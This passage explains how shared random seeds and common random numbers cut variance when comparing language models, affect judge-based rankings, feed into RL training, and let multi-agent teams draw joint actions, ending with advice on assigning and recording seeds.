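The matching that ruins a vote is useful to a developer who wants to know whether a new version of a model is better than the old one. Let X be the old model's score on a question and Y the new one's. The variance of the difference, which determines how many samples the developer needs, is

Var(Y − X) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y).

The last term, the covariance, is positive if the models tend to succeed on the same draws and zero when they draw separately. With common random numbers, lucky or unlucky draws move both scores in the same direction, so their effect largely cancels when the developer subtracts one score from the other.

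Suppose the question has two possible answers, and the old model answers correctly with probability 0.7 and the new one with probability 0.75.

| Random numbers | Both right | Only the new model right | Only the old model right | Both wrong | Variance of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 0.525 | 0.225 | 0.175 | 0.075 | 0.3975 |
| Common | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.0475 |

The average difference is 0.05 in both rows. To measure it with a standard error of 0.01, the developer needs 3,975 pairs of answers with separate random numbers but only 475 with common ones. When there are only two possible answers, Gumbel sampling always produces the second row, because the new model then picks the right answer on every draw where the old one does.

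Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues tested the idea on Llama models with four-option questions in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025). Common Gumbel noise needed 40% fewer samples than separate draws to estimate the gap between 1-billion- and 3-billion-parameter models to within about 0.034. The reduction reached 75% for more similar models, but there was essentially none for very different ones because their scores were almost uncorrelated. The reduction they derive from the formula is exact for repeated answers to one prompt, but it overstates the benefit over a whole benchmark because two models that answer the same questions already have correlated scores.

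Common numbers can change the outcome when a judge compares answers in pairs. In the two-answer example, the new model wins 22.5% of comparisons and loses 17.5% with separate numbers, while with common numbers it wins 5% and never loses. The margin is the same, so the ranking of two models does not change, but with three models it can. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give an example with two prompts, on which three models produce the better answer with these probabilities:

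| | First prompt | Second prompt | Average win rate, separate numbers | Average win rate, common numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.1545 | 0.0525 |
| Model 2 | 0.48 | 0.9 | 0.1568 | 0.0225 |
| Model 3 | 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.1623 | 0.03 |

Model 1 ranks last with separate random numbers and first with common ones. The common numbers give the more sensible ranking here, because Model 1 gives the better answer most often on average, 70% of the time against 69% and 69.5% for the other two models. In a test with 500 real questions and GPT-4o as the judge, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a compressed version of it tied for first with separate numbers, but only the original ranked first with common numbers.

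When two models being compared write the same answer, nobody has to grade it, because the difference in score is zero. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring What Matters*, use this to save on paid judges. Their software draws a whole text from the base model, and each newer version copies or replaces it, using the same accept-or-reject rule that lets two communicating copies agree as often as their probabilities allow. On three training runs of a small Qwen model, this cost 46% to 51% less than separate sampling at the same precision, counting both writing and grading. The comparison used runs that had already finished, and the budgets came from a fixed list. The saving on grading is smaller if the developer also wants the base model's own average score, because every distinct answer then has to be graded.

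Developers also use this technique in training. *Cord* (2026) compares a diffusion language model's rewards under different settings of the rule for filling in tokens. It uses the same token draws for every setting tried on a prompt, and proves that this never increases the variance of the difference in rewards. *LLaDA 1.5* (2025) shares random samples between the model in training and a fixed reference model, which reduces the variance if the two models' estimates are positively correlated.

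A developer should share only the randomness that doesn't matter to the comparison. For models that inject noise as they generate, the documentation for the training library verl-omni recommends giving all attempts on one graphics processor the same noise window, the part of generation when noise is added. The attempts still explore differently within that window, so GRPO can learn from the differences in reward, whereas sharing all the randomness would make the attempts identical.

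### Training agents to draw joint actions

A team of agents can use a common seed to draw one action for the whole team instead of one each. Schroeder de Witt, Foerster and colleagues trained small neural networks to do this without communicating (*Multi-Agent Common Knowledge Reinforcement Learning*, 2018). Their method, MACKRL, relies on common knowledge. Two agents that can see each other can each work out which objects are in view of both, so the positions of those objects are common knowledge. The seed is common knowledge too, since every agent has it from the start.

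In the version for pairs, each agent goes through the same steps whenever it has to act:

1. It uses what the whole team has in common to divide the team into pairs, with the seed settling any random choice.
2. It uses what it has in common with its partner to compute a probability for each combination of their actions, such as "both attack the enemy on the left".
3. It draws one combination with the seed and carries out its own part.

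The partner does the same calculation, so it draws the same combination. One option in the second step is to let each agent choose for itself, so that it can use everything it sees, including things its partner can't.

By the averaging argument, a team with one goal and no opponent has a best plan that needs no seed, but drawing joint actions can help the agents find that plan during training. Suppose two agents score 1 if both choose A, 2 if both choose B, and 0 otherwise, and each currently chooses A with probability 0.7. If each agent evaluates its own actions separately, A averages 0.7 and B averages 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, so both move further toward A. If they draw joint actions, they compare 1 for "both A" with 2 for "both B" and move toward B.

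MACKRL beat both independent learning and ordinary joint learning in a simple game with a payoff table. It also outperformed COMA and QMIX, then two of the best methods, in StarCraft II battles. The number of ways to pair up a team grows quickly with its size, reaching 10,395 for 11 agents, but using only a fixed random selection of pairings reduced performance modestly. Noisy observations could lead agents to compute slightly different probabilities, as different prompts do for copies of a model. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest correlated sampling for this case, and in the simple game performance fell gradually as the noise increased.

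Patil and colleagues' newer method, in which agents rank themselves by private random numbers, suits tasks where identical agents must do different things. MACKRL's common random draw also works for tasks where they must do the same thing.

### Who sets the seed and who sees it

In all of these methods, software outside the model's text handles the random numbers, so the operator has to set them and the copies don't need to read them. A developer using a hosted model with no seed setting can still request separate attempts but can't space them evenly or pair them with another model's attempts. Corvelo Benz and colleagues note that pairing requires access to the models' next-token probabilities, which a provider has but an outside customer may not.

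Having one program assign every seed is safest. verl-omni's recommended code takes the seed from the index of the graphics processor that runs the attempt. The documentation describes this as a flaw, because the results then change with the number of processors, and suggests that the program launching the run pass an explicit seed instead.

Adding a replica's number to a common seed can make separate runs repeat each other. If a developer runs ten replicas from seed 42 and later ten more from seed 43, the runs use seeds 42 to 51 and 43 to 52, so they share nine of their ten seeds. If the prompts are also the same and reach the replicas in the same order, most of the second run repeats the first. A program can avoid this by hashing the run's name, the replica's number and the request's number to get each seed.

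In a paired comparison, both models should get the same seed for the same attempt at a question, and a new seed for each further attempt. If the developer used one seed throughout, repeated attempts at a question would be duplicates, and the seed could push answers to different questions toward the same letter.

Agents that use a shared seed to sample joint actions must hold the seed while they act, so in a contest each agent has to keep it secret from the opponent.

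Copies that vote or check one another's work should have separate seeds. Only the operator can ensure this, since copies can't see their sampler seeds. The operator can also record the seed with each answer, so an auditor can spot supposedly separate judgments that came from the same draws.
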